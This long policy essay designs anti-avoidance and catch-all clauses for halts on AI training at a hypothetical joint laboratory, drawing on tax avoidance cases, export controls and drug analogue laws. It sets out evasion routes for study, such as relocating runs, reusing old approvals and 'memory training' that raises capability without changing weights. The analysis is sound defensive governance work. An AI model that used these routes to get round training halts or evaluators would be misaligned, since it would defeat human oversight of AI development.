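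As in Liberty Global's case, compliance with a halt should therefore come first and the argument afterwards. When the evaluators question a run, the team should save a checkpoint, stop, and leave the weights unused until the evaluators decide. An honest team would lose a few days and could then resume from the checkpoint. The evaluators also need a deadline, perhaps ten working days, after which the run may continue unless they have given written reasons against it. Without a deadline, a minority that wanted a longer or wider halt could get it by questioning every run.

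## General anti-avoidance clauses

A general anti-avoidance clause requires a tribunal to deny the benefit of an arrangement that complies with every other rule but defeats the purpose of those rules. The Supreme Court's ruling against Mrs Gregory was different, because it found that her six-day company did not meet the tax statute's conditions, properly read.

Canada enacted a general anti-avoidance clause in 1988, after years of closing loopholes one at a time. In *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada described how Parliament would write a specific rule, advisers would find gaps in it, and the statute would grow longer and easier to exploit. Corporate tax revenue in 1985–86 fell $1.2 billion short of the first forecasts, and a later account attributed the shortfall largely to companies' unexpected use of old losses. A joint laboratory could expect this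 cycle to run faster, because training methods change within months and amending a charter may take years.

### The parts of a clause

To apply such a clause, a tribunal has to answer five questions:

- Did someone gain a benefit?
- Which arrangement produced it?
- How much did the benefit matter among the reasons for the arrangement (the purpose test)?
- Does the result defeat the rules that the person relied on (the abuse test)?
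- What remedy would take the benefit away?

The first two questions exclude very little. In the United Kingdom's *Finance Act 2013*, an arrangement includes any understanding or series of transactions, even if it is not legally enforceable. Clauses differ mainly in the purpose test, the abuse test and the remedy.

Four texts have been especially influential. In 2024, Canada amended its clause, section 245 of the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985). The United Kingdom has had its rule since 2013. Article 6 of the European Union's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive, adopted in 2016, requires every member state to have a clause for corporate tax. The principal purpose test comes from a multilateral convention that amends many bilateral tax treaties at once and was drawn up through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

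| Text | Purpose test | Abuse test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada before 2024 | Applies unless the transaction was primarily for genuine purposes other than the tax benefit | Misuse or abuse of the tax provisions | Reasonable adjustments that deny the benefit |
| Canada since 2024 | Tax benefit was one of the main purposes | The same, but a significant lack of economic substance tends to indicate abuse | The same, plus a 25% penalty if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction |
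| United Kingdom | Tax advantage was the main purpose or one of them | Nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action | Just and reasonable adjustments, plus a 60% penalty |
| EU directive | Tax advantage was the main purpose or one of them | The advantage defeats the law's object or purpose, and the arrangement is not genuine | The authority ignores the arrangement; states may add penalties |
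| Principal purpose test | Treaty benefit was one of the principal purposes | Benefit refused unless granting it fits the treaty's object and purpose | No treaty benefit |

The EU treats an arrangement as "genuine" if it has valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality. A disguised training run could pass this test because it does real work, so Canada's test, which compares an arrangement's result with the rule's purpose, suits AI better.

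The texts also differ on who has to prove abuse. In Canada and the United Kingdom, the tax authority must. Under the principal purpose test, once the authority reasonably concludes that obtaining a treaty benefit was a principal purpose, the taxpayer loses that benefit unless someone establishes that granting it would fit the treaty.

### "Sole", "main" and "one of the principal"

Suppose the drafters of a halt named the joint laboratory but forgot one member's national laboratory. A week after the vote, a team moves its programming model there. The halt does not apply at the national laboratory, electricity is 20% cheaper, and several engineers live nearby.

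If the clause covers only arrangements whose sole purpose is to escape the halt, the electricity saving is a complete defence, and almost any team could find a similar one. If escaping the halt must be the main purpose, the tribunal has to rank the team's reasons, and the team will submit evidence of the electricity saving. If the clause says "one of the principal purposes" or "one of the main purposes", which differ little in practice, the tribunal only has to find that escaping the halt was an important reason. Advisor.ca's *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* calls Canada's move from a "primary purpose" test to a "one of the main purposes" test a significant reduction of the threshold.

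A purpose test with a low threshold also covers innocent planning, such as a team choosing a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP to stay under the limit. The team must then rely on the abuse test, which can protect it because a numerical limit is meant to permit smaller runs. A drafter who weakens the purpose test should therefore take more care over the abuse test.

### Deans Knight

By the end of 2007, Forbes Medi-Tech, a struggling Canadian drug research company, had about $90 million of losses and tax credits that it had too little income to use. Canadian companies may carry losses forward for 20 years. But under section 111(5), a company can no longer use its old losses if someone acquires control of it, unless it continues the same or a similar business. "Control" means owning enough voting shares to elect most of the board.

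Forbes made a deal with Matco, a venture capital firm. Forbes moved its assets and liabilities to a new parent company, leaving little in the old company except the tax losses. Matco paid about $3 million for a debenture (a form of loan) that it could convert into 35% of the old company's voting shares and all of its non-voting shares, which together made up 79% of the equity. The parent kept the other 65% of the voting shares, and Matco guaranteed it at least $800,000 for them whether or not the parent sold them.

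Without Matco's consent, the old company could not issue shares, pay dividends, sign contracts or do anything except examine and pursue the new business that Matco would find for it. An agreement signed by every shareholder could have counted as control, so Matco's managing director bought 100 shares through a separate company that did not sign.

Matco found a fund manager that wanted to invest in cheap corporate debt after the 2008 crash. The old company took the name Deans Knight and raised more than $100 million from the public. Between 2009 and 2012, it deducted nearly $65 million of its old losses and credits. The tax at stake was about $21.6 million, according to Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023).

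By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, everyone accepted that Matco had never acquired control in the statutory sense. The Tax Court had ruled for the company because Matco lacked "effective control", but the Federal Court of Appeal had ruled against it because Matco had "actual control". The Supreme Court also ruled against the company, by seven to one, but held that both lower courts should have worked out why Parliament cared about control instead of replacing one test of control with another.

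Justice Rowe, for the majority, looked for the rule's purpose in its text, the surrounding provisions and its history. The text removes the losses only when both the controlling owners and the business change, which suggests a concern with continuity. The surrounding provisions tax each taxpayer on its own income and give relief for losses to whoever suffered them. The history showed that the concern was older than the current test. A 1958 version applied when new shareholders bought more than half the shares, and by 1960 a commentator had noticed that a buyer could avoid it by purchasing a single share before the year ended. Parliament changed the test in 1963, when the finance minister complained of people buying empty companies for their losses.

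Rowe concluded that the share test was only a means of stopping unrelated parties from acquiring companies to use their losses against income from another business, for the benefit of new shareholders. Matco had achieved the "functional equivalent" of control, and the company's only link with its past was its tax losses. Morris and Stirling (2023) describe the majority's method as "results-driven".

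Justice Côté, dissenting, thought the majority had overridden Parliament's choice. Since 1988 the Act had contained a broader test, control in fact, which Parliament applied to some provisions but not to this one. She argued that if legislators leave a highly foreseeable gap open, they probably meant to, and that functional equivalence "has no known boundaries". She also relied on testimony, accepted by the Tax Court, that the parent company believed it was free to refuse Matco's offer for its shares. In its court filing, hosted by the Tax Executives Institute, the company pointed out that Parliament uses the word "control" in more than 90 provisions.

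The majority had a good answer to Côté's argument about Parliament's choice. A test of control in fact would also have covered a lender with influence over a troubled company, so Parliament could reject that test without approving of what Matco did. But Côté's argument had succeeded two years earlier in *Alta Energy*, where the court found that Canada had deliberately left an exemption in its treaty with Luxembourg without safeguards. Drafters of AI rules should expect the same argument. New York's legislators removed distilled models from their AI law, and a developer there could cite the removal as permission. If the drafters of a halt consider and reject a wider rule, they should record why.

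### The objection from certainty

York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023) says that Canada's clause "invariably injects some uncertainty" into tax planning. People who follow the published rules may learn only years later that doing so did not protect them. In a joint laboratory, this could stop useful work, since an engineer who might face a penalty even after obeying the written limit may not start a permitted run. Such a clause could also give whoever controls the tribunal a second chance to win votes they had lost.

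One reply is to make the abuse test hard to meet, as the British rule does with its "double reasonableness" test. The judge must decide whether anyone could reasonably think the arrangement was reasonable. A scheme therefore stands if the judge disapproves of it but accepts that sensible people could defend it. Dixon calls the British approach "minimalistic". But Hatjantonas (2012), writing while the rule was still a draft, doubted that its wording was as narrow as its designers intended, and warned of a drift towards a more intrusive rule.

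The British rule also relies on an advisory panel. HMRC (2018), the tax authority, describes the panel's members as completely independent of HMRC. It must follow a procedure involving the panel before its adjustments take full effect. The panel's opinion does not bind a court, but the court must take it into account. The court must also consider the guidance the panel had approved when the taxpayer acted, which is why HMRC dates each edition.

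Canada relies more on published examples. *IC 88-2 and new GAAR* (Ton-That, 2024), an internal memorandum from its tax agency, confirmed that the examples in an older circular would have the same outcomes under the amended clause. A taxpayer can avoid the 25% penalty by showing that it reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about an almost identical transaction.

Canadian courts also apply the clause only when the specific rules, properly interpreted, do not cover the arrangement. Rowe added that the clause mostly affects well-advised parties who can judge the risk. Deans Knight's prospectus had warned investors that the tax agency might successfully challenge the losses.

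These replies reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. Rowe's point about well-advised parties applies strongly to a laboratory that starts a few frontier runs a year. But a new laboratory has no past cases to guide it, so its board should publish perhaps twenty worked examples, some permitted and some forbidden, on the day the clause takes effect. Clearing individual projects in advance would also help.

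### Whether such clauses reduce avoidance

The evidence from tax is encouraging but limited. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The general anti-avoidance rule*, studied countries that enacted or strengthened such a rule. They used a stacked difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in firms' behaviour around each reform with the change among unaffected firms, then pools the comparisons. Tax avoidance fell by a statistically and economically significant amount. It fell most among firms that had previously avoided the most tax, and among firms in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof.

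*The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance in China* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) covers 517 firms from 2006 to 2010 and finds less tax avoidance after China's clause took effect in January 2008. But the clause was part of a new corporate tax law that also changed the tax rate, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the clause caused.

Krishna, in *GAAR and The Westminster Principle*, describes the Canadian tax agency's record in applying its general anti-avoidance clause as mixed, and says that frustration with it led to the 2024 amendments. Such clauses may also have side effects. *Anti Tax Avoidance Rules and the Real Effects on Foreign Direct Investment*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that anti-avoidance measures, including general clauses, led to economically meaningful declines in the growth of foreign investment. The equivalent for a joint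 laboratory would be members moving work into programmes that its charter does not cover.

All this research concerns firms that want to pay less tax. It is weak evidence of how states would behave under a ban on training, where the gain from avoidance may be strategic and there is no tax bill to correct. A drafter can reasonably expect some deterrence from a general clause but should not loosen the specific limits because of that.

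### The benefit when no tax is at stake

A better model has no agreed price, so a laboratory's tribunal should measure the benefit in permissions, votes and days. A team benefits if it can do something the halt would have forbidden, get approval with fewer votes, or use a model before its waiting period ends.

The tribunal also needs a baseline. Canadian courts may consider what the taxpayer might reasonably have done if the tax benefit had not existed. Suppose the fast camp has 60 votes and arranges a deployment so that it technically counts as ordinary business, which needs 51 votes instead of 70. The deployment can now go ahead when it otherwise could not. If states with 75 votes had already supported the deployment, the arrangement would have gained them nothing, and the clause should not apply.

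The cautious camp can benefit in the same way. It needs 50 votes to defeat an ordinary budget item but only 40 to order a halt. If it finds a technically valid way to block the budget with a halt, it needs ten fewer votes to do so.

The remedy should then put the activity or decision back into the class it avoided. The deployment goes to the board, where it needs 70 votes, and nobody uses the model in the meantime. If a project has already used 2 million chip-hours, the tribunal could deduct them from the laboratory's next allowance for capabilities work. Adding a penalty at the British rate of 60% would bring the deduction to 3.2 million.

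### Why the rules must state their purpose

Rowe could draw on more than sixty years of statutes, debates and commentary to find the purpose of one tax provision. A tribunal applying a new halt might have only a compute threshold, from which it could infer little about the halt's purpose. Suppose a team distils the laboratory's best old model into one that takes less compute to run, during a halt on training above 10^27 FLOP. If the halt is meant to prevent more capable models, the distillation is probably harmless as long as the new model is no better than the old one. If the halt is meant to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a copy that is easier to run defeats it. If the halt is meant to save electricity, the distillation serves its purpose.

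To address this problem, the OECD's convention adds a statement to the preamble of the treaties it amends, alongside the principal purpose test. The statement says that their purpose is to prevent double taxation without creating opportunities for avoidance. Canada's 2024 amendments also added a preamble, which balances protecting the tax base against taxpayers' need for certainty.

For the laboratory, a purpose article might read: "A halt prevents the laboratory, its contractors and its members' programmes from obtaining a more capable model, so that members have time to deal with a danger named in the vote. The 70-vote rule ensures that nobody relies on a new model until members with 70 votes have accepted the risk. The 51-vote rule prevents a minority from blocking the laboratory's other work."

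The last sentence is easy to leave out. Without it, the only stated purposes would be cautious ones, and the tribunal would have no basis for finding that a minority had abused the rules. The article should also list any gaps the drafters left on purpose, such as the 10^25 FLOP allowance for repairs.

### A draft clause

The following draft combines Canada's focus on results with Britain's narrow abuse test:

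1. "This article applies only where no other article, properly interpreted, prevents the advantage.
2. An advantage means being able to do something that these rules would otherwise forbid, delay or make subject to more votes. It also means being able to block or delay something with fewer votes than these rules would otherwise require.
3. The tribunal shall deny an advantage if obtaining it was one of the main purposes of an arrangement, and if nobody who knew the facts could reasonably regard the arrangement as consistent with the purpose article.
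4. An arrangement includes any step, series of steps, vote or delay, whoever carries it out.
5. The tribunal shall treat the arrangement as the activity or decision it replaced, and may make any further order that is just and reasonable to remove the advantage.
6. Whoever alleges abuse must prove it. An arrangement that closely follows a published example of permitted conduct is not abusive."

Cowx and Kerr's results suggest that paragraph 6 loses some deterrence by placing the burden of proof on the accuser. That loss is worth accepting, because either camp can bring a case and easy accusations would become another way to delay work. The team should still have to explain its reasons, since it knows them best. Members should appoint the tribunal by 70 votes, so that neither the 60-vote camp nor the 40-vote camp can choose its members alone.

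### Abuse by either camp

Suppose the halt exempts projects that the board approved earlier, including a hospital model with a budget of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The approval specifies the project number and budget but not the training data. After the vote, the fast camp moves the hospital team and its data elsewhere and uses the approval to train a programming model.

This resembles Deans Knight, with the old approval in place of the old losses. The advantage is a run above the limit during a halt, and the swap makes little sense for any other reason. The exemption was meant to let the laboratory finish work whose risks the board had already considered, and none of that work remains. The tribunal should treat the run as a new one, which the halt forbids. The exemption would still apply if the hospital team had replaced half its data because the first version misread scans, since the project would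 still be the one the board approved.

Suppose the charter limits each halt to six months, and the cautious camp votes for a new one on the day each expires. With four halts, the camp can use its 40 votes to stop large training runs for two years without breaking any rule. If it cites a new danger found by evaluators each time, it is using the power as intended. But the tribunal could find abuse if the fourth resolution repeats the first word for word after evaluators have confirmed that the original fault is fixed. It could then treat the renewal as ordinary business, which would require eleven more votes.

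In practice, the double reasonableness test would make that finding rare. A state that distrusts the repair can usually find a respectable expert who agrees, and the tribunal would then have to let the halt stand. The same test protects the fast camp's debatable projects. But repeated halts are easy to foresee, so a drafter should address them with a specific rule, such as requiring 51 votes for any halt that begins within six months of the last.

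## Catch-all clauses for activities nobody listed

The draft anti-avoidance clause applies only when someone has arranged matters to gain an advantage. Suppose that during a halt, engineers discover a new way to make models more capable, and the halt's list of forbidden methods does not mention it. They were not trying to avoid the rules, so the clause does not apply, but the laboratory is about to get the stronger model that the halt was meant to delay. A catch-all clause covers this case by extending a rule to unlisted activities that meet a general description, whatever the people doing them intended.

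### How export controls cover unlisted goods

Governments keep lists of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. No list can include every pump and valve that might help a weapons programme, so export laws add a catch-all based on how the buyer will use the goods. Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) covers use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, military use in countries under an arms embargo, and use as parts for military goods exported without permission.

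Suppose a company in Flanders, in northern Belgium, wants to sell a vacuum pump to a foreign buyer. It goes through these steps:

1. The company checks the EU's list. If the pump is on it, the company needs a licence and the catch-all is irrelevant.
2. If the pump is not listed, the company still needs a licence if the authorities have informed it that the pump is or may be intended for one of the named uses.
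3. If the authorities have told it nothing but the company is itself aware of such a use, it must notify them, and they decide whether it needs a licence.
4. If the company merely has grounds for suspicion, the answer depends on the country. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2025) explains that member states may extend the licence requirement to suspected uses, and a later notice from the European Commission (2026) records that Flanders and Wallonia have done so. The Flemish company therefore needs a licence.

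A company in a member state that has not extended the rule could lawfully ship the same pump on the same suspicion.

The United States has similar rules in Part 744 of its Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended them to supercomputers and chip factories in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The main provision is now section 744.23, *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. One paragraph requires exporters to get a licence for any item subject to the regulations, even screws, if they know it will be used to make chips at an advanced chip plant in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

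In these regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it when an exporter deliberately avoids learning the facts. Under section 744.23, an exporter that knows a plant makes chips but honestly does not know whether they are advanced needs a licence only for certain listed goods, such as chip-making equipment.

BIS can also tell a company that a specific export needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will end up in one of the named uses. Only one senior official, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give this "is informed" notice, and BIS must confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days. A company that has received no notice must still obey the general rule. In August 2022, the government used such notices to stop Nvidia from selling the A100 and H100 to China, about six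 weeks before it published its rule on chip performance.

A notice takes effect quickly and is clear to the company that receives it. But it binds only that company, so a competitor can make the sale instead, and officials can't send one about a transaction they haven't heard of.

### What the knowledge condition lets through

An exporter who sells a pump to a customer that secretly builds missiles has done nothing wrong if the exporter had no reason to suspect it. That is fair to the exporter, but the missile programme still gets the pump. A buyer can make suspicion less likely by lying, or by ordering through a trading company so that the manufacturer never learns who the final user is. The buyer can also change its plans after delivery, which a rule based on what the exporter knew at shipment can't prevent.

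Rented computing was another gap in the US chip rules. The rules already required a licence to sell advanced chips to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, although this was unclear to many in the industry until BIS issued guidance in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could rent time on chips in another country's data centre instead of owning them.

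BIS restricted such rentals in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or the other listed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops use to suggest products.

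The new rule also applies when a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company. Its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, and centres that were already doing this have 90 days to get one. Whether some earlier rentals were already illegal is disputed, and Morrison Foerster call the government's position contestable. BIS took four years after the first chip rule to write an explicit rule on rentals, although renting computing was an ordinary business throughout.

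A joint laboratory's catch-all clause should apply to outsiders, such as its chip supplier, only if they know about the unlisted activity. But the laboratory's managers can find out what their own teams are doing, so a halt should stop an unlisted activity whether or not the managers knew about it. Their knowledge should affect only the penalty.

### Designer drugs and the lists they escape

Makers of designer drugs combine slight modification with relabeling. A chemist changes a few atoms in a banned drug so that the new molecule has much the same effect but is not on any list, and a seller markets it as bath salts or plant food. Legislators have tried four ways of dealing with this.

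The oldest approach is to ban each substance by name. The name leaves no doubt about what the law covers, but the list always lags behind the market. European monitors recorded 101 new substances in 2014, nearly two a week. Britain had banned more than 500 by name when its interior ministry, the Home Office (2018), published an early-warning report. Officials usually need evidence of harm before they can ban a substance, and sellers can trade it lawfully while officials gather that evidence.

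The US Analogue Act of 1986 covers unlisted drugs that resemble listed ones. Courts treat a substance intended for human consumption as a banned drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a tightly restricted drug and it has, or the seller claims it has, a substantially similar effect. The statute joins these conditions with "or", but in the leading case, *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the government accepted that it had to prove both similar structure and similar effect.

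According to the opinion, published by FindLaw, Stephen McFadden supplied white powders to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up", and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. The store's owner paid $15 a gram and resold them for $30 to $70. McFadden often labelled the packets "not for human consumption" or stated that they contained no analogues of certain listed drugs. Both phrases came from the Analogue Act, which suggests that whoever wrote the labels knew of it.

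A jury convicted him on all nine counts. The judge had told jurors that the defendant must have intended people to consume the drugs, but not that he must have known they were controlled. The Supreme Court unanimously set aside the appeals court's judgment and sent the case back for that court to decide whether the error had mattered. It held that prosecutors can prove the necessary knowledge in two ways. They can show that the seller knew the substance was controlled, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew which substance it was and what features made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) noted that this could make convictions harder to obtain.

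Chief Justice Roberts doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

The United States moved to banning drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, as a whole chemical class. The Drug Enforcement Administration did this by temporary order in February 2018, and Congress's *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made the ban permanent. The law describes five ways of altering the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing one of its rings, and bans any substance produced by one or more of them. Officials may publish a list of examples, but a substance's absence from that list does not make it legal.

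A chemist can apply this definition by looking at a molecule's structure, so nobody has to argue about whether two drugs are "substantially similar". But the class contains thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) reports criticism that the definition includes inactive substances and leaves out dangerous opioids with a different structure. Nitazenes, which are strong opioids unrelated to fentanyl, began spreading in the American drug supply around 2019. The class ban may have contributed to their spread, although China also banned the whole fentanyl class that year. A 2019 bill would have avoided this gap in coverage by banning opioids according to the receptor they act on.

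Britain went furthest with its Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which bans the supply of any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already banned by name, along with activities such as health care and research.

### What happened after Britain's ban

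The British law is the best documented of the four, because it required an official review after 30 months. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compares the periods before and after the ban took effect in May 2016.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Used a new psychoactive substance in the past year, ages 16–59, England and Wales | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| The same, ages 16–24 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
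| Users who last got theirs from a shop | 25% | 13% |
| Users who last got theirs from a stranger | 2% | 8% |
| New substances first identified in the UK that year | 8 | 8 |
| Prisoners in Scotland who had used them in prison | 11% | 18% |
| Related deaths in a year, England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Related deaths in a year, Scotland | 125 | 304 |

After the ban, the open trade in the drugs largely disappeared. Police identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling them. Of the 104 British websites that had sold them, some stayed open under the ban, but only three of these were still active in August 2017. Another 17 had announced a move to elsewhere in the EU. The number of people aged 16 to 59 who used the drugs each year fell from about 244,000 to 143,000.

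Part of the trade moved to street dealers. In Manchester, dealers appeared near the closed shops almost immediately. Drug workers and users also described people going back to heroin, cannabis or cocaine. The review could not measure how many did, so it could not show whether total drug use had fallen.

The ban did not cause all of these changes. Police had closed many shops before it began, and there was no similar region without a ban to compare against. Most of the Scottish deaths involved the sedative etizolam, usually together with heroin or methadone. The Home Office's review concluded that the law had met most of its aims. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by Transform, a charity that campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, called the review an admission of extensive failure.

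Both accepted that new substances had kept appearing, even though the law was supposed to stop them. The Home Office's first explanation is that manufacturers sell worldwide, so they still gain by avoiding other countries' lists. Its second is that Britain's older law on named drugs carries heavier penalties than the new ban, so sellers still gain by dealing in drugs the older law doesn't name. The same could happen under a halt if a team lost a year's computing for using a listed method but got only a warning for using an unlisted one.

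Sellers also relabeled products to claim the exemptions. Those selling nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, argued that it was a medicine because hospitals use it. The Court of Appeal ruled that canisters were not medicinal products if their makers had not intended them for medical use and they were supplied purely for recreation. A ban that defines substances by their effect also needs a reliable test of that effect. Before prosecuting over a new compound, the authorities had to commission laboratory work to show that it was psychoactive.

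### How judges narrow general words

Ending a list with "or any other activity" may cover less than the words suggest, because judges often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as those listed. Lawyers call this principle *ejusdem generis*. For example, a 1919 American law made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. Its definition listed cars, trucks and motorcycles, then added "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". William McBoyle was convicted of having a stolen aeroplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because everything on the list ran on land.

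If a halt forbids "pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or any other activity that improves a model", a tribunal could apply the same reasoning and limit "any other activity" to methods that change a model's weights, as all the listed ones do. A method that leaves the weights unchanged might then fall outside the ban.

American courts also refuse to punish people under a law that is too vague to follow. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a catch-all clause in a law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions. The law named burglary, arson and extortion, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had tried for years to decide how much risk was enough, without finding a consistent answer. The Analogue Act has survived most vagueness challenges, and in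 *McFadden* the Court observed that requiring proof of knowledge reduces the problem.

The word "similar" is also hard to apply. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges under the Analogue Act because chemists could not agree on how to judge whether two structures were substantially similar. AI researchers would disagree at least as much about whether a new method is similar to fine-tuning.

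A drafter can reduce these problems by stating that the listed examples do not limit the general words, and by defining similarity by a measurement. The power to stop an activity can also be broader than the power to punish it. A team loses little if the evaluators mistakenly pause its work for a few days, but it could reasonably object to a penalty for breaking a rule that nobody could have understood beforehand.

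### Testing three designs on a new training method

Suppose the laboratory's best model scores 140 on the evaluators' capability index when the halt begins. Five months later, a team invents a method it calls memory training. The model works through ten million problems and writes notes on what succeeded. Another program then condenses the notes into a file that the model reads before each task. After three weeks the model scores 149, although its weights, and therefore its hash, have not changed.

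A different team has invented a way to compress the hospital model so that it runs on half as many chips. This changes the weights but does not improve the model. A good clause would stop the memory training and allow the compression, but a clause that depends on changes in weights would do the opposite.

A drafter can follow an illustrative list with "any activity of similar effect", but if "similar effect" is left undefined, the memory team can rely on *McBoyle*. The clause could instead cover any activity that gives the laboratory a system scoring more than 3 points above its best model on the date of the vote. The compression would then be lawful, and the memory training would be covered once the system's score passes 143, which would take about a week if the score rises steadily. This test works only if the evaluators know about the work and test the system while it is under way. The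 evaluators could require regular tests of any project that uses a frontier model and more than 10^24 FLOP, whether or not the team calls it training.

Another design, like the British drug law, forbids everything it does not expressly permit. Memory training is then forbidden from the first day, and the evaluators do not have to measure anything. But the team will probably describe memory training as "running a finished model", which any workable list must permit. That permission therefore needs conditions, for example that the outputs go to users and that the team keeps nothing that would improve the model. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar condition on types and quantities of chemicals.

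This design also forbids the compression until someone approves it, and requests can pile up. If teams propose 40 new techniques a month and the evaluators can review 25, 90 will be waiting after six months. The fentanyl law limits this delay by letting certain registered researchers start work 30 days after giving notice. A board could do the same for small models. The strongest models should still need the evaluators' explicit approval. The board should also not add permissions by ordinary vote, because the fast camp could then use its 60 votes to permit everything.

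The remaining design is an annex of forbidden methods that officials can amend quickly. Engineers can look up whether a method is forbidden, but both new methods are lawful until someone adds them. Amendments can be slow. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) took account of changes that international control bodies had made during 2024, but it took effect only in November 2025. Even if the evaluators hear of memory training on day 15 and list it on day 22, the team has already finished. An entry should therefore also forbid the use of anything the method has already produced.

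Politicians can remove items from an annex as well as add them. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*) added the weights of certain advanced AI models to the US control list, and the government formally removed that entry in November 2026.

The voting rules make amendment even harder. If adding a method takes 51 votes, the fast camp can block every addition, but if it takes 40, the cautious camp can list anything it dislikes, including the compression. The charter could instead let only the evaluators propose an entry, which would take effect at once and lapse after 60 days unless members with 40 votes confirmed it. The cautious camp could then keep the evaluators' entries in force without being able to add its own.

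| Design | Memory training | Compression of the hospital model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples plus a measured "similar effect" | Stopped after about a week | Allowed | Depends on frequent testing |
| Everything covered unless permitted | Forbidden from the first day, if the permissions are tight | Forbidden until approved | Harmless work waits in a queue |
| Fast-amended annex | Allowed until the evaluators list it | Allowed | New methods get a head start |

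For the few models near the frontier, a list of permitted activities is worth its delays, because a week of progress may be impossible to take back. For everything else, the measured-effect clause blocks less harmless work. An annex is still useful alongside it as a record of what the evaluators have decided, as long as nobody can treat a method's absence as permission. The clause might read:

1. "During a halt, nobody bound by it may carry out any activity that gives the laboratory a system scoring more than 3 points above its best model on the date of the vote. This applies whether or not the activity changes a model's weights.
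2. The methods in the annex are examples. They do not limit paragraph 1, and a method's absence from the annex does not make it lawful.
3. The evaluators may notify a team in writing that paragraph 1 covers, or is likely to cover, its work. The team must then stop.
4. The tribunal may penalise a team only if it ignored such a notice, knew that the halt covered its work, or knew the facts that brought the work within paragraph 1."

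Paragraph 3 works like an "is informed" notice, and the words "likely to cover" let the evaluators act before the score passes 143. Paragraph 4 adapts the two kinds of knowledge in *McFadden*. The memory team could not claim as a defense that it had never read the halt if it had watched the score rise to 149.

A team may be in the middle of an experiment when it receives a notice. Under the fentanyl law, registered scientists who are already studying a substance when it is banned may continue if they apply for permission within 90 days. That works for drugs because more research doesn't make the samples more dangerous. In memory training, 90 more days could be enough to build the forbidden system several times, so the team should be allowed to keep its data and apply to resume, but not to continue while it waits.

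## Proof, disclosure and advance rulings

The measured-effect clause stops memory training only if the evaluators learn of the training before the team has finished it. A broad clause therefore needs supporting provisions that require early disclosure, set out who must prove what, let honest teams find out whether the clause covers their work, and pause a doubtful run until the dispute about it is settled.

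### How tax authorities learn of schemes

Since 2004, British firms that design and sell certain tax avoidance schemes have had to describe each new one to HMRC, the tax authority. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which its users must put on their tax returns. The regime, known as DOTAS, first covered two high-risk types of scheme and later widened (National Audit Office, 2012).

A promoter has little reason to call its own product avoidance, so the regime relies on hallmarks, which are features that trigger the duty to report. HMRC's guidance, *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes*, describes them as mostly hypothetical tests. One is whether a promoter could charge a premium fee for the scheme, and another is what an informed observer would conclude about it. The real promoter's intentions do not matter. A promoter must report a scheme within five days of first marketing it.

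Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013) counts about 587 disclosures in 2004/05, 121 in the year to September 2012 and 77 in the following year. The fall could mean fewer schemes or fewer honest promoters. The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* credits the disclosure regime with reducing some opportunities for avoidance, but finds little evidence that HMRC was preventing the sale of contrived schemes. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)* describes searching payroll data for schemes that promoters had hidden, which suggests that some had stopped reporting.

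HMRC has since gained the power to number a scheme without the promoter's cooperation if it reasonably suspects that the promoter should have disclosed it. By September 2022 it had numbered 19 schemes this way and won 14 tribunal cases over failures to notify, according to Ross Martin's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK 2020-21*. One earlier win protected more than £40 million of tax and forced the promoter to name over 1,000 users.

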